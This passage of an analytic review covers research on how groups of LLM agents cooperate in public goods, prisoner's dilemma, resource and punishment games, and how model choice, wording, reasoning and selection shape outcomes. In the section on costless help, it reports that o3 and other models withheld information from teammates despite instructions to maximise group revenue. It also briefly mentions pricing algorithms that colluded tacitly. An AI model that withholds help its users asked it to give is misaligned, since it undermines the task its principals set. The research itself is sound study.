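When agents copy higher earners, the habit that spreads depends on population size. In Huynh and colleagues' simulation, copying favoured Qwen when there were six agents, just enough for one game. At 90 per cent risk, groups drawn from the resulting populations reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when a model was picked at random. With 30 agents mixing at random, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

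The models' habits were the same in both simulations, and the results differ because of whom each agent is compared with. Within a single game, whoever contributes less always earns more, since all six players face the same pool and the same lottery. For example, if one Qwen player gives 18 units and five Gemini players give 20 each, the pool reaches 118 and falls short of the target. At 90 per cent risk, Qwen then expects 2.2 units and each Gemini player 2.0, so in a population of six, the others are more likely to copy Qwen.

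If the same Qwen player is in a population with 29 Gemini players, and any group containing it misses the target, its expected payoff is still 2.2 units. But each Gemini player has only a 5 in 29 chance of being grouped with Qwen, and its expected payoff is 20 units otherwise. Its average is about 16.9, so copying now favours Gemini. In the full simulation, the winner had changed by the time the population reached seven or eight.

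At low risk, Qwen won at both population sizes, although its groups fell far short of the best possible payoff. The winners stayed the same when Huynh and colleagues resampled the games or strengthened the effect of payoffs on copying, but sometimes changed when payoffs had only a weak effect or when one of the five models was left out. So even if habits are fixed, we can't predict which one will take over without also knowing how many agents there are, how they are grouped and which other models are available.

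### How far models differ

Five models playing one game is weak evidence for a general claim. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, under the same rules and payoffs. The models were much more alike in other respects. For example, every model scored between 0.62 and 0.85 in games where players gain by matching each other's choices. Differences in general competence therefore seem unlikely to explain the gap in cooperation.

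In the paper's analysis, the developer is the best predictor of cooperation, ahead of model size, reasoning ability and generation, but the ranges within developers suggest a looser connection. Anthropic's four larger models cooperate at rates between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent, while its two smaller Haiku models are near 40. OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 and 6.3 for GPT-5. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 for Gemini 3. If these are habits, they belong to a particular version of a model, so a company that upgrades its agents could unintentionally change how they treat one another.

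A model's average cooperation rate can also hide its strategy. Models played against copies of themselves, other models and scripted opponents, so the rate for a model that reciprocates depends partly on whom it met. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in round one, stayed above 54 per cent through round nine and dropped to zero in round ten, the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in that round, while GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7 per cent throughout. Knowing which round was last changed Gemini's play greatly, Claude's less and GPT-5 Nano's hardly at all, so models also differ in how sensitive they are to the rules.

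An older set of tournaments gives clearer evidence of the same point. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament began with 24 players, two for each strategy or model. Every player played all the others, and the number of players using each strategy or model in the next phase depended on the square of its score relative to the average. Payne and Alloui-Cros prompted the models to maximise their total score and gave them the probability that the match would end after each round.

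Payne and Alloui-Cros set the chance that the game ends after each round at 10, 25 or 75 per cent. With their payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), two players using grim trigger who keep cooperating expect 3/(1 − δ) each, where δ is the chance of another round. Defecting at once brings 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds only if δ is at least one half, which is true only in the first two settings.

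| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini played roughly in line with the theory, while GPT-4o mini cooperated most where cooperation was least advantageous. In the 75 per cent tournament, GPT-4o mini had no players left by the third phase, and Gemini grew from two players to 16 out of 24. According to 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*, Gemini's explanations took account of the remaining rounds 94 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for OpenAI's models. Apparently, OpenAI's models usually considered the length of the game, but it had little effect on their play.

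Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the models they used are now outdated. But a drop from 77 to 2 per cent is hard to attribute to chance, and it counts against the idea that language models in general ignore incentives. It better supports the narrower claim that some models respond to a given incentive and others don't, so we can't predict a group's end state from the payoffs alone.

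The choice of model also matters in much larger groups. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models repeat a network experiment that Gracia Lázaro and others had run with people. In one version, 625 players sat on a grid and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, four each on average. The nine models reached markedly different levels of cooperation under identical payoffs. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had in the human groups.

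The individual players were much less like people. On the grid, human players cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Llama players averaged 29 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The Llama players also reacted differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of them with players who chose at random brought the round-to-round fluctuations closer to the human pattern when the network stayed fixed, but it did not make the remaining Llama players react to their neighbours as people did.

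The match in group totals is less impressive because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose the model for its closeness to those totals. The narrow spread is more informative, since copies of one model share a single habit of play while people vary in theirs. Even so, copies of one model can behave quite differently if their surroundings differ. On a second network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, the standard deviation for Llama was 15 points, close to the human figure of 16.

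### How much the goal and the wording explain

An apparent habit may be a reasonable reading of the instructions. In their original prompt, Huynh and colleagues called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach its target, but they never told the player what to aim for. A model could fairly conclude that its job was to help the group reach the target of 120, even at zero risk.

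Huynh and colleagues tested this by first replacing the loaded phrases with neutral ones, and then adding an opening that told each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. Average contributions per player were as follows.

| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
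| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording changed little, but stating the goal almost eliminated zero-risk contributions from Claude and Gemini and cut Qwen's by nearly three quarters. Only Grok kept contributing at zero risk much as before. The objection therefore holds for the other three models, even on the test that seemed most damning, because they can stop contributing when it is pointless if they are told the goal.

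The objection is weaker when there is some risk. With the goal stated, Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 units at both 10 and 90 per cent risk. Strong caution could produce the same pattern, and these games can't rule it out. GPT-4o mini's tournament record also shows that stating a goal isn't always enough, since its prompt asked for the highest total score.

GPT-5.6 Luna is the clearest exception to the habit view. Even under the original prompt, it distinguished zero risk from some risk. With the goal stated, its contribution rose from 7.7 units at low risk to the full share at high risk. This disproves any claim that language models as such cannot adjust to the stakes. However, at 10 per cent risk the best plan is to give nothing, and 53 of Luna's 60 players still gave something. Huynh and colleagues tried only one phrasing of the goal, and only with groups of identical models. They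 did not test a version that asked players to maximise the group's payoff, so they could not tell whether a clear goal or a selfish one made the difference.

Small changes in wording sometimes affected play more than any change in risk did. The original prompt twice hinted at an equal split, for instance by mentioning "an average of 2 per player per round". Deleting the hints did not significantly lower any model's contributions, which suggests the hints had not been causing them. Without the hints, Grok's players gave nearly everything they had, and Qwen's average rose from about 18 units to 35. Qwen's groups had reached the target in none of 30 games and now reached it in all 30, though they earned less because they contributed more than they needed to. A rewording that kept every rule cut Grok's contributions from 35 units to 21. Anyone who tested these two models with a single prompt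 would have mistaken the prompt's effect for the model's character. Claude, Gemini and Luna contributed about the same on average under all of these wordings, so it is fairer to describe their play as a habit of the model itself.

Cooperation could also depend on what a model infers about the other players. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models seemed to treat copies of themselves specially because they expected copies to choose as they did, and they cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects to be matched has good reason to cooperate, even in the last round, because the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This reasoning may account for some of the cooperation in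 the 25-model comparison, but it can't explain the contributions in the collective-risk game at low risk. At 10 per cent risk, if all six players make the same choice, they can expect 36 units each if they give nothing and only 20 if they contribute their share.

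## The view that stronger reasoning and optimisation push groups towards free-riding

Under the third explanation, groups should cooperate less as their members get better at pursuing payoffs. If cooperation is instead only a habit left over from training, it could rise or fall with each new model.

The argument starts from the payoffs of the public goods game. In a single round, free-riding earns more whatever the others do, so a player can discover this without predicting anyone's behaviour. Cooperating in a repeated game requires a player to expect that the others will contribute, and that they will stop if it doesn't. An agent that is improving at the game should therefore discover free-riding first, and once most of a group has discovered it, anyone who still contributes loses by doing so. The same applies whether the agent reasons for longer, it learns from rewards, or its users replace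 it with whichever agent earns more. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that independent learners in one-round dilemmas tend to end up defecting for this reason.

### Reasoning models in a game with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Seven copies of one model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in its group's pot. Each pot paid out 1.6 times its contents, split equally among that group's members.

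The agents had another 20 tokens per round and kept whatever they didn't spend on sanctions. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took away 3. Each agent earned 40 tokens in a round if nobody contributed, and 52 if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished. With all seven agents in one group, a contributed token returned 0.23 to the agent that gave it. The experimenters changed the agents' labels every round so that no agent could build a reputation. The prompts did not state a goal.

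The design adapts Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's (2006) experiment with human participants, who increasingly moved to the group with sanctions even if they had first preferred the other group. The table compares these participants with the models. "Free-riding" here means giving 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Choosing the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free-riding | Earnings per round |
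|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
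| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

These averages fit the view well, since the four ordinary models contributed more than every reasoning model and never free-rode. Play over the 15 rounds supports it less. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found four patterns. The ordinary models settled on high contributions. The o1-mini agents abandoned the sanctioning group, and their contributions fell to zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about the same amount, often 10 tokens, whatever happened. Groups of o1-preview, and of o3-mini at high effort, swung between contributing and free-riding.

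Only o1-mini behaved as predicted. The steady contributions of o3-mini look more like the habits described in the previous section. The evidence for unstable play comes from one run of each model, because more runs would have cost too much.

Comparing o3-mini across its three reasoning settings is a cleaner test, since they differ only in how much the model reasons. Its contributions rose with reasoning effort, which is the opposite of what the view predicts, but its earnings fell. Rewards only move tokens between players, and each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so contributions of 12.6 should have brought average earnings of about 47.5. High-effort agents earned only 37.0 because punishment destroyed the difference, leaving them worse off than if nobody had contributed or punished. The same calculation explains how GPT-4o mini could contribute more than GPT-4o and still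 earn less than o1-preview.

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. The ordinary models played only with copies of themselves and never encountered a free-rider, so we can't tell whether they could have deterred one.

GPT-4o also sorted the agents' written explanations by type. In the cooperative groups, 92 per cent of the explanations for a contribution cited cooperation, compared with 28 per cent for o1-mini. In another 28 per cent of its explanations, o1-mini openly planned to free-ride, which agents in the cooperative groups almost never did. These explanations fit the view, but they may be rationalisations, and they describe the reasoning of a single model.

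When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the rules, with one run for each change, Llama still gave more than o1-mini. Llama gave 18.7 to 18.8 tokens at multipliers of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.5, so its cooperation may be a default. o1-mini gave 4.0, 5.4 and 1.4 tokens at the same multipliers. A prompt that described the game as a community project reduced o1-mini's free-riding from 69 to 46 per cent.

### Newer models defect with or without reasoning

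Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their games in early 2025, with models that are all now old. Tewolde and colleagues tested newer ones in four one-round games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the older GPT-4o.

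The newer models defected almost every time, including Gemini with its reasoning switched off. Only GPT-4o still cooperated, in about half of its decisions in three of the games and a fifth in the public goods game. Newer models therefore seem to free-ride more in one-round games, but reasoning before answering can't be the whole cause. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even ordinary models on text written by reasoning models.

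The prompt also told every player to maximise its own points. Defecting was the correct way to do that, so a model that defected was following instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal, so the two studies measure different things. In the 25-model comparison described earlier, a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability did.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

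On this view, agents free-ride because they earn more by doing so. This does not explain why an agent would refuse to help when helping would not lower its own payoff and it has been instructed to help.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (*More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, 2026) built a game to look for such refusals. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces, most of which other agents hold. Agents can request pieces and send copies at no cost, and a public list shows who holds what. All agents are prompted to maximise the system's total revenue. A simple program completes about 204 tasks by requesting everything it needs, sending whatever others ask for and submitting finished tasks immediately.

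OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent as many, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent. These two results fit the paper's title, but the wider sample doesn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65, while the small GPT-4.1 mini reached 6. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, a correlation would need to be about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

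A group can fail because its members are unwilling to help or unable to do the work. Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate these causes.

| Model | Normal play | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
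| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

When a program answered every request, o3 performed almost perfectly, so it could handle the tasks. But its groups still failed when a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini withheld information.

This is convincing for o3 but less so for o3-mini. In normal play, o3-mini answered 95 per cent of the requests it received. Its results fell from 50 to 17 per cent when a program made the requests, although perfect requests should have made its work easier. The automation seems to have changed how o3-mini responded, perhaps by flooding it with messages, so this condition doesn't measure only its willingness to cooperate.

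Agents that withheld gained nothing by it, so better pursuit of payoffs cannot explain their behaviour, even in a capable model. However, a small bonus for sharing improved the groups that had been withholding. Groups that struggled with the work did better with explicit instructions.

### Looking further ahead

In some games, stronger reasoning should favour restraint. GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, had agents repeatedly decide how much to take from a shared resource. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the smaller models in GovSim as consistently using up the resource despite good intentions. Curvo and colleagues replicated the study in 2025 and extended it to other languages. The original models are now outdated, but the results show that groups can also fail through weak reasoning.

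*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of a simpler resource game, in which every player takes either a modest share of the stock or double that share. If everyone is modest, each player earns 2 units a round and the stock grows back completely. If everyone takes double, each earns 4 units once and the stock is gone for good. Over 20 rounds, each player earns 40 units in the first case and 4 in the second. An agent that doesn't foresee the collapse won't avoid it, however much it cares about the group. Foresight doesn't remove the temptation to take double, though, because a player still earns more by doing so in any single round.

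In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) argues theoretically that, outside a certain class of games, agents playing an endlessly repeated game end up close to an equilibrium of the repeated game if they meet three conditions. Their initial beliefs must give at least some weight to how the others really play, they must update those beliefs from what they observe, and in the long run they must respond almost optimally to them.

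That result concerns stability, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Kang's distinction between two ways of reasoning bears more directly on free-riding. An agent that predicts only the next move and responds to it will settle on the equilibrium of a single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. An agent that compares whole plans for the rest of the game can sustain cooperation. So a little strategic reasoning could lead to free-riding, and more could restore cooperation. Kang reports that simulations with the open model Qwen 3.5-27B confirmed these predictions. But the agents that planned ahead were following a procedure designed for that purpose, so their success doesn't show that the model would plan this way by itself.

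Optimisation can also produce cooperation that outsiders would rather prevent. Kang cites pricing algorithms that kept prices above the competitive level without communicating.

### When users copy the strategies that earn most

To study the effects of competition, researchers have had models write complete strategies and then let the successful ones spread. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, populations of 12 started with four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Aggressive players took over in 14 per cent of the runs with GPT-4o's strategies and 4 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, whereas they would have taken over in a third of the runs if payoffs had made no difference.

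When the models criticised and rewrote their strategies first, these figures rose to 19 and 16 per cent. With 100 runs per setting, the rise for GPT-4o could easily be chance, but the one for Claude probably isn't. The rewritten aggressive strategies earned more because they cooperated more, so the rise doesn't show that optimisation helps aggression itself. Random errors, which flipped 10 per cent of moves, helped aggressive players further, raising the figures to 28 and 37 per cent, possibly because an occasional defection then looked like an accident.

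Those models date from 2024, and each match had only two players. Willis and colleagues tested larger groups with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies under instructions to be selfish and 512 under instructions to serve the group, then turned each strategy into a program. Each of 512 simulated users chose a model and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, each user's agent played at least four games of 20 rounds, and the user then compared results with one other user chosen at random. The better the other user had done, the more likely the first was to switch to the same model and attitude.

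Besides the resource game, they used a public goods game and a version of the collective-risk game in which at least half of the group must contribute each round. The table gives averages after 2,000 generations. Efficiency runs from 0, the lowest total a group can earn, to 100 per cent, the highest.

| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
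|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The best evidence for the view is that, in large groups, copying the top earners nearly wiped out the gains from cooperation in the public goods game. Copying also favoured the model whose selfish strategies did the most harm in that game. Groups made up entirely of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies earned close to the lowest possible total, yet those strategies spread to 65 per cent of users. Gemini's selfish strategies were much more willing to cooperate, and they ended with 16 per cent.

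Willis and colleagues attribute the effect of group size to the chance of meeting only cooperators. If half of all users are group-minded, a group-minded agent in a group of four has a one in eight chance that all three of its partners are group-minded. Such groups do very well, which gives others a reason to copy them. In a group of 64, the chance is practically zero.

A second possible reason for part of the collapse is that the payoffs changed along with the number of players. The experiment can't separate this reason from the first. The multiplier in the public goods game stayed at 2 for both group sizes, so a contributed unit returned 0.5 to its giver in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The giver's net loss on each contributed unit therefore nearly doubled.

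In the previous section, a larger population removed the reward for contributing less, but every group still had six members. Here the population is fixed and group size varies, so the two results don't conflict.

The simulations show what selection can do to a population, but they provide little evidence about reasoning. The selfish attitude came from the instructions, and Willis and colleagues did not compare stronger models with weaker ones.

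### Changing what self-interest recommends

Tewolde and colleagues accept that capable agents will defect in a one-round dilemma. Their reply is that designers can change the game so that an agent pursuing only its own payoff has a reason to cooperate. They tested four ways of doing this:

- With repetition, the same players meet again, and they don't know which round will be the last.
- With reputation, players get new partners each round and see how those partners behaved before.
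- With mediation, players may hand their move to a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance.
- With contracts, players agree on payments between them that depend on their moves.

All four rest on one theorem. If a game has a one-round equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and another combination of moves would leave every player better off, then the modified game has an equilibrium that gives the players those higher payoffs. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that each player's plan is still a best response after any sequence of moves, so no threat is empty. For repetition and reputation, the probability of another round must be high enough. Reputation also requires that players see the records of their partners' earlier partners. If players see less than this, or remember only a limited number of rounds, a weaker version of the theorem holds, in which some threats may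 be empty.

The proof uses the grim trigger from the first section. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0. With these payoffs, cooperation holds whenever the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent, and the experimenters set that chance at 80 per cent.

A mediator can get the same result in a single round. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 otherwise. A contract could instead make a lone defector pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is best whatever the other player does.

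The theorem doesn't rule out bad outcomes, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. Somebody also has to think of a good mediator or contract. In the experiment, every agent proposed one and the group voted. The next table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that players achieved, first with all six model configurations equally common and then after 1,000 steps in which the configurations that earned more became more common.

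| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection by payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | – |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection removed most of the little cooperation that existed without a mechanism, but made cooperation almost complete under repetition, mediation or contracts. This contradicts any claim that optimisation pushes groups towards free-riding whatever the rules. The models usually justified their choices by their own payoffs, so the result doesn't depend on their being generous.

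The theorem covers all four mechanisms, but their results differed widely, which counts against relying on it alone. An equilibrium in which everyone cooperates is of little use if the players don't find it. Reputation did worst, and extra information about earlier partners made it slightly less effective. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet.

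GPT-4o, the only model that had often cooperated without a mechanism, earned the least under both mediation and contracts. It frequently failed to delegate to the mediator the group chose, and sometimes picked a worse move at random to stay unpredictable. Under these rules, better reasoning helped players cooperate.

Selection by payoff thus harmed the large groups in Willis and colleagues' simulations and helped the small ones in CoopEval, but the games also differed in other important ways. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, players knew which round was the last and saw only how many others had cooperated. In a group of 64, one player's cooperation hardly affected what the others did next. The repeated games in CoopEval had two or three players, who saw each other's moves and could not tell when play would end. Mediators and contracts don't depend on players seeing each other's moves,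 so they might work in larger groups too, but Tewolde and colleagues tested them with at most three players and assumed that every agreement would be enforced.

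## Does costly punishment raise cooperation among AI agents?

Researchers expect punishment to raise cooperation among AI agents mainly because it usually does so among people. In the Fehr and Gächter experiment described earlier, more than four fifths of players in fixed groups gave everything in the last round when they could punish one another. *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), by the same two economists, provided further evidence. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter compared societies in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), using groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds, with the same endowment and return from the pot as in Fehr and Gächter's earlier experiment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that people gave an average of 3.0 of their 20 tokens in the last round without punishment and 15.2 with it.

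Costly punishment doesn't always raise cooperation, even among people. Herrmann and his co-authors found that antisocial punishment, in which people punish those who contribute, varied between societies. Where it is common, the threat of punishment no longer gives people an incentive to contribute.

A contributed token returns 0.4 to its giver, so a player who keeps it gains 0.6. If each punishment point costs the target 3 tokens, contributing is worthwhile only when each withheld token draws at least 0.2 extra points from the rest of the group. Players must also know about the fines and respond to them, and they must not spend so much on punishing that they wipe out the gains from contributing.

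### Contributions fall in groups of small open models

The game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* has the same endowment, group size and return. In the version with punishment, an agent can spend up to 10 points on each target, and each point spent takes 3 from the target. Final contributions were lower with punishment than without it in four of the nine models that could be compared, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment.

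In the median model, agents used punishment in 97 per cent of runs, and each spent 2.5 points on it per round. That spending takes 7.5 points from the targets, so the group loses 10 points per member per round. Full contribution earns each member only 12 points more than no contribution, so punishment at that level would use up most of the gain from cooperating, even if it led everyone to contribute fully.

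Contributions also fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models. The paper concludes that these agents react to punishment in the opposite way to people. That may be right, but the correlation can't establish it, because agents that cut their contributions also give the others more reason to punish. Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never punished, and their contributions did not change. Without punishment, Qwen3-14B gave exactly half of its endowment in the first and last rounds of every run, and Qwen3-8B gave all of its endowment. These fixed contributions look like defaults, so they are little evidence of how the two models would respond to a fine.

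Most of the models also cooperated more than people do without punishment. Punishment helps people because their contributions otherwise decay to about 15 per cent of the endowment. Without it, only one of the eleven models ended near zero, while eight gave at least 78 per cent in the last round, and four of those gave at least 97 per cent. A group that already gives 97 per cent has almost no room to improve, which explains why punishment failed to help some models but not why others got worse.

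Contributions had more room to rise in Teo's experiments. He ran six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from 2024, in the same four-player game with the same cost of punishment. The table gives average contributions in the last round, out of 20 tokens. For four of the sizes, Teo also tested a different name for the punishment, keeping its cost and effect the same.

| Parameters | No punishment | Called "deduction" | Called "fee" | Called "points" | Called "punishment" |
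|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | – | – | – |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | – | – | – |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Under the "deduction" wording, contributions fell by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens with punishment, whereas among people they rise by about 12. Teo reports no margins of error for these differences, and the six models are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results. Still, contributions were lower with punishment in 17 of the 18 comparisons in the table, and none showed a rise close to the one among people.

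### Whom the agents punish

Teo measured how the punishment an agent received changed with its contribution. A positive slope means that agents punished high contributors more than low contributors.

| Parameters | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 |
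| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 |

At three of the six sizes, agents who gave more were punished more. In these groups, punishment made contributing even less profitable, so we'd expect agents that respond to incentives to contribute less. At two other sizes, punishment hardly depended on contributions.

Only the largest model aimed its punishment mostly at low contributors. If the slope counts punishment points, each token withheld drew 0.25 points and lost the agent 0.75 tokens, more than the 0.6 it gained by keeping the token. The largest model would then have punished accurately enough to make contributing worthwhile, yet its contributions didn't rise, so the problem would lie in how the agents responded to punishment, not in how they aimed it. If the slope counts tokens lost, the fines were too weak to make contributing worthwhile.

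People who punish contributors are often retaliating. Another possible motive, from the evolutionary models described earlier, is to get ahead of the contributor. Teo found little sign of retaliation in his agents. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it handed out in the next ranged from −0.13 to 0.12 across model sizes. He suggests that the agents simply punish whoever stands out by contributing most, and do so from the first round. That describes the 1.5-billion and 14-billion models well. However, the 7-billion model began by punishing low contributors and later switched to high contributors, so something during play must have changed its targets.

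### What the agents knew

The prompts may explain much of this. Teo prints the prompts from his simulation code and says they are exact. The prompt asking for a contribution describes the pot, the number of rounds, everyone's past contributions and the agent's own past earnings. It doesn't mention a punishment stage or fines. The prompt asking whom to punish lists the contributions in the current round and the price of punishment, but gives no history and doesn't mention whether the agent was punished.

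If the agents saw nothing else, the experiment could not test deterrence or retaliation, because an agent must know about fines to be deterred by them and remember being fined to retaliate. At most, a fined agent would see that it had earned less than the pot should have paid. If it had also contributed a lot, it might conclude that contributing pays badly. This could produce a small fall in contributions like the one Teo observed, even if no agent was reacting to the punishment itself.

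The human experiments also hid who had punished whom, but the players knew that a punishment stage was coming and saw what they had lost. Teo's result therefore shows only that his set-up doesn't reproduce the human effect. These models might still respond to a threat of punishment if they were told about it.

### Wording and unreadable answers

The name given to the punishment sometimes affected contributions more than whether punishment was available. For the 14-billion-parameter model, changing "punishment" to "points" lowered the final contribution by 4.8 tokens, while adding a punishment stage under the "deduction" wording lowered it by 2.2. For the 7-billion-parameter model, calling the punishment a "fee" changed its effect on contributions from a decrease to a small increase. No word consistently produced the highest or lowest contributions. "Punishment" produced the highest of the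 four at three of the four model sizes, so the word's unpleasant associations can't be what lowers contributions.

Teo instead attributes the fall to the economic cost of punishing. But the costs were identical under all four labels, and the results still differed by up to 4.8 tokens. The cost may explain part of the fall, but wording clearly affects these models in ways that economics doesn't predict.

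The set-up can change how much the same model contributes. Both studies tested the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. Without punishment, the smaller model gave 15.6 tokens in the last round in Teo's game and about 9.6 in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. The larger model gave 12.5 and about 15.8, so the ranking of the two models reversed. The payoffs were the same, so the likely causes are the prompts and technical settings. In the second study, presenting an agent's description of itself as a table instead of a sentence raised the 7-billion model's contributions by 21 per cent of the endowment, or about 4 tokens. A difference of 2 tokens between games with and without punishment could therefore disappear if the experiment were set up slightly differently.

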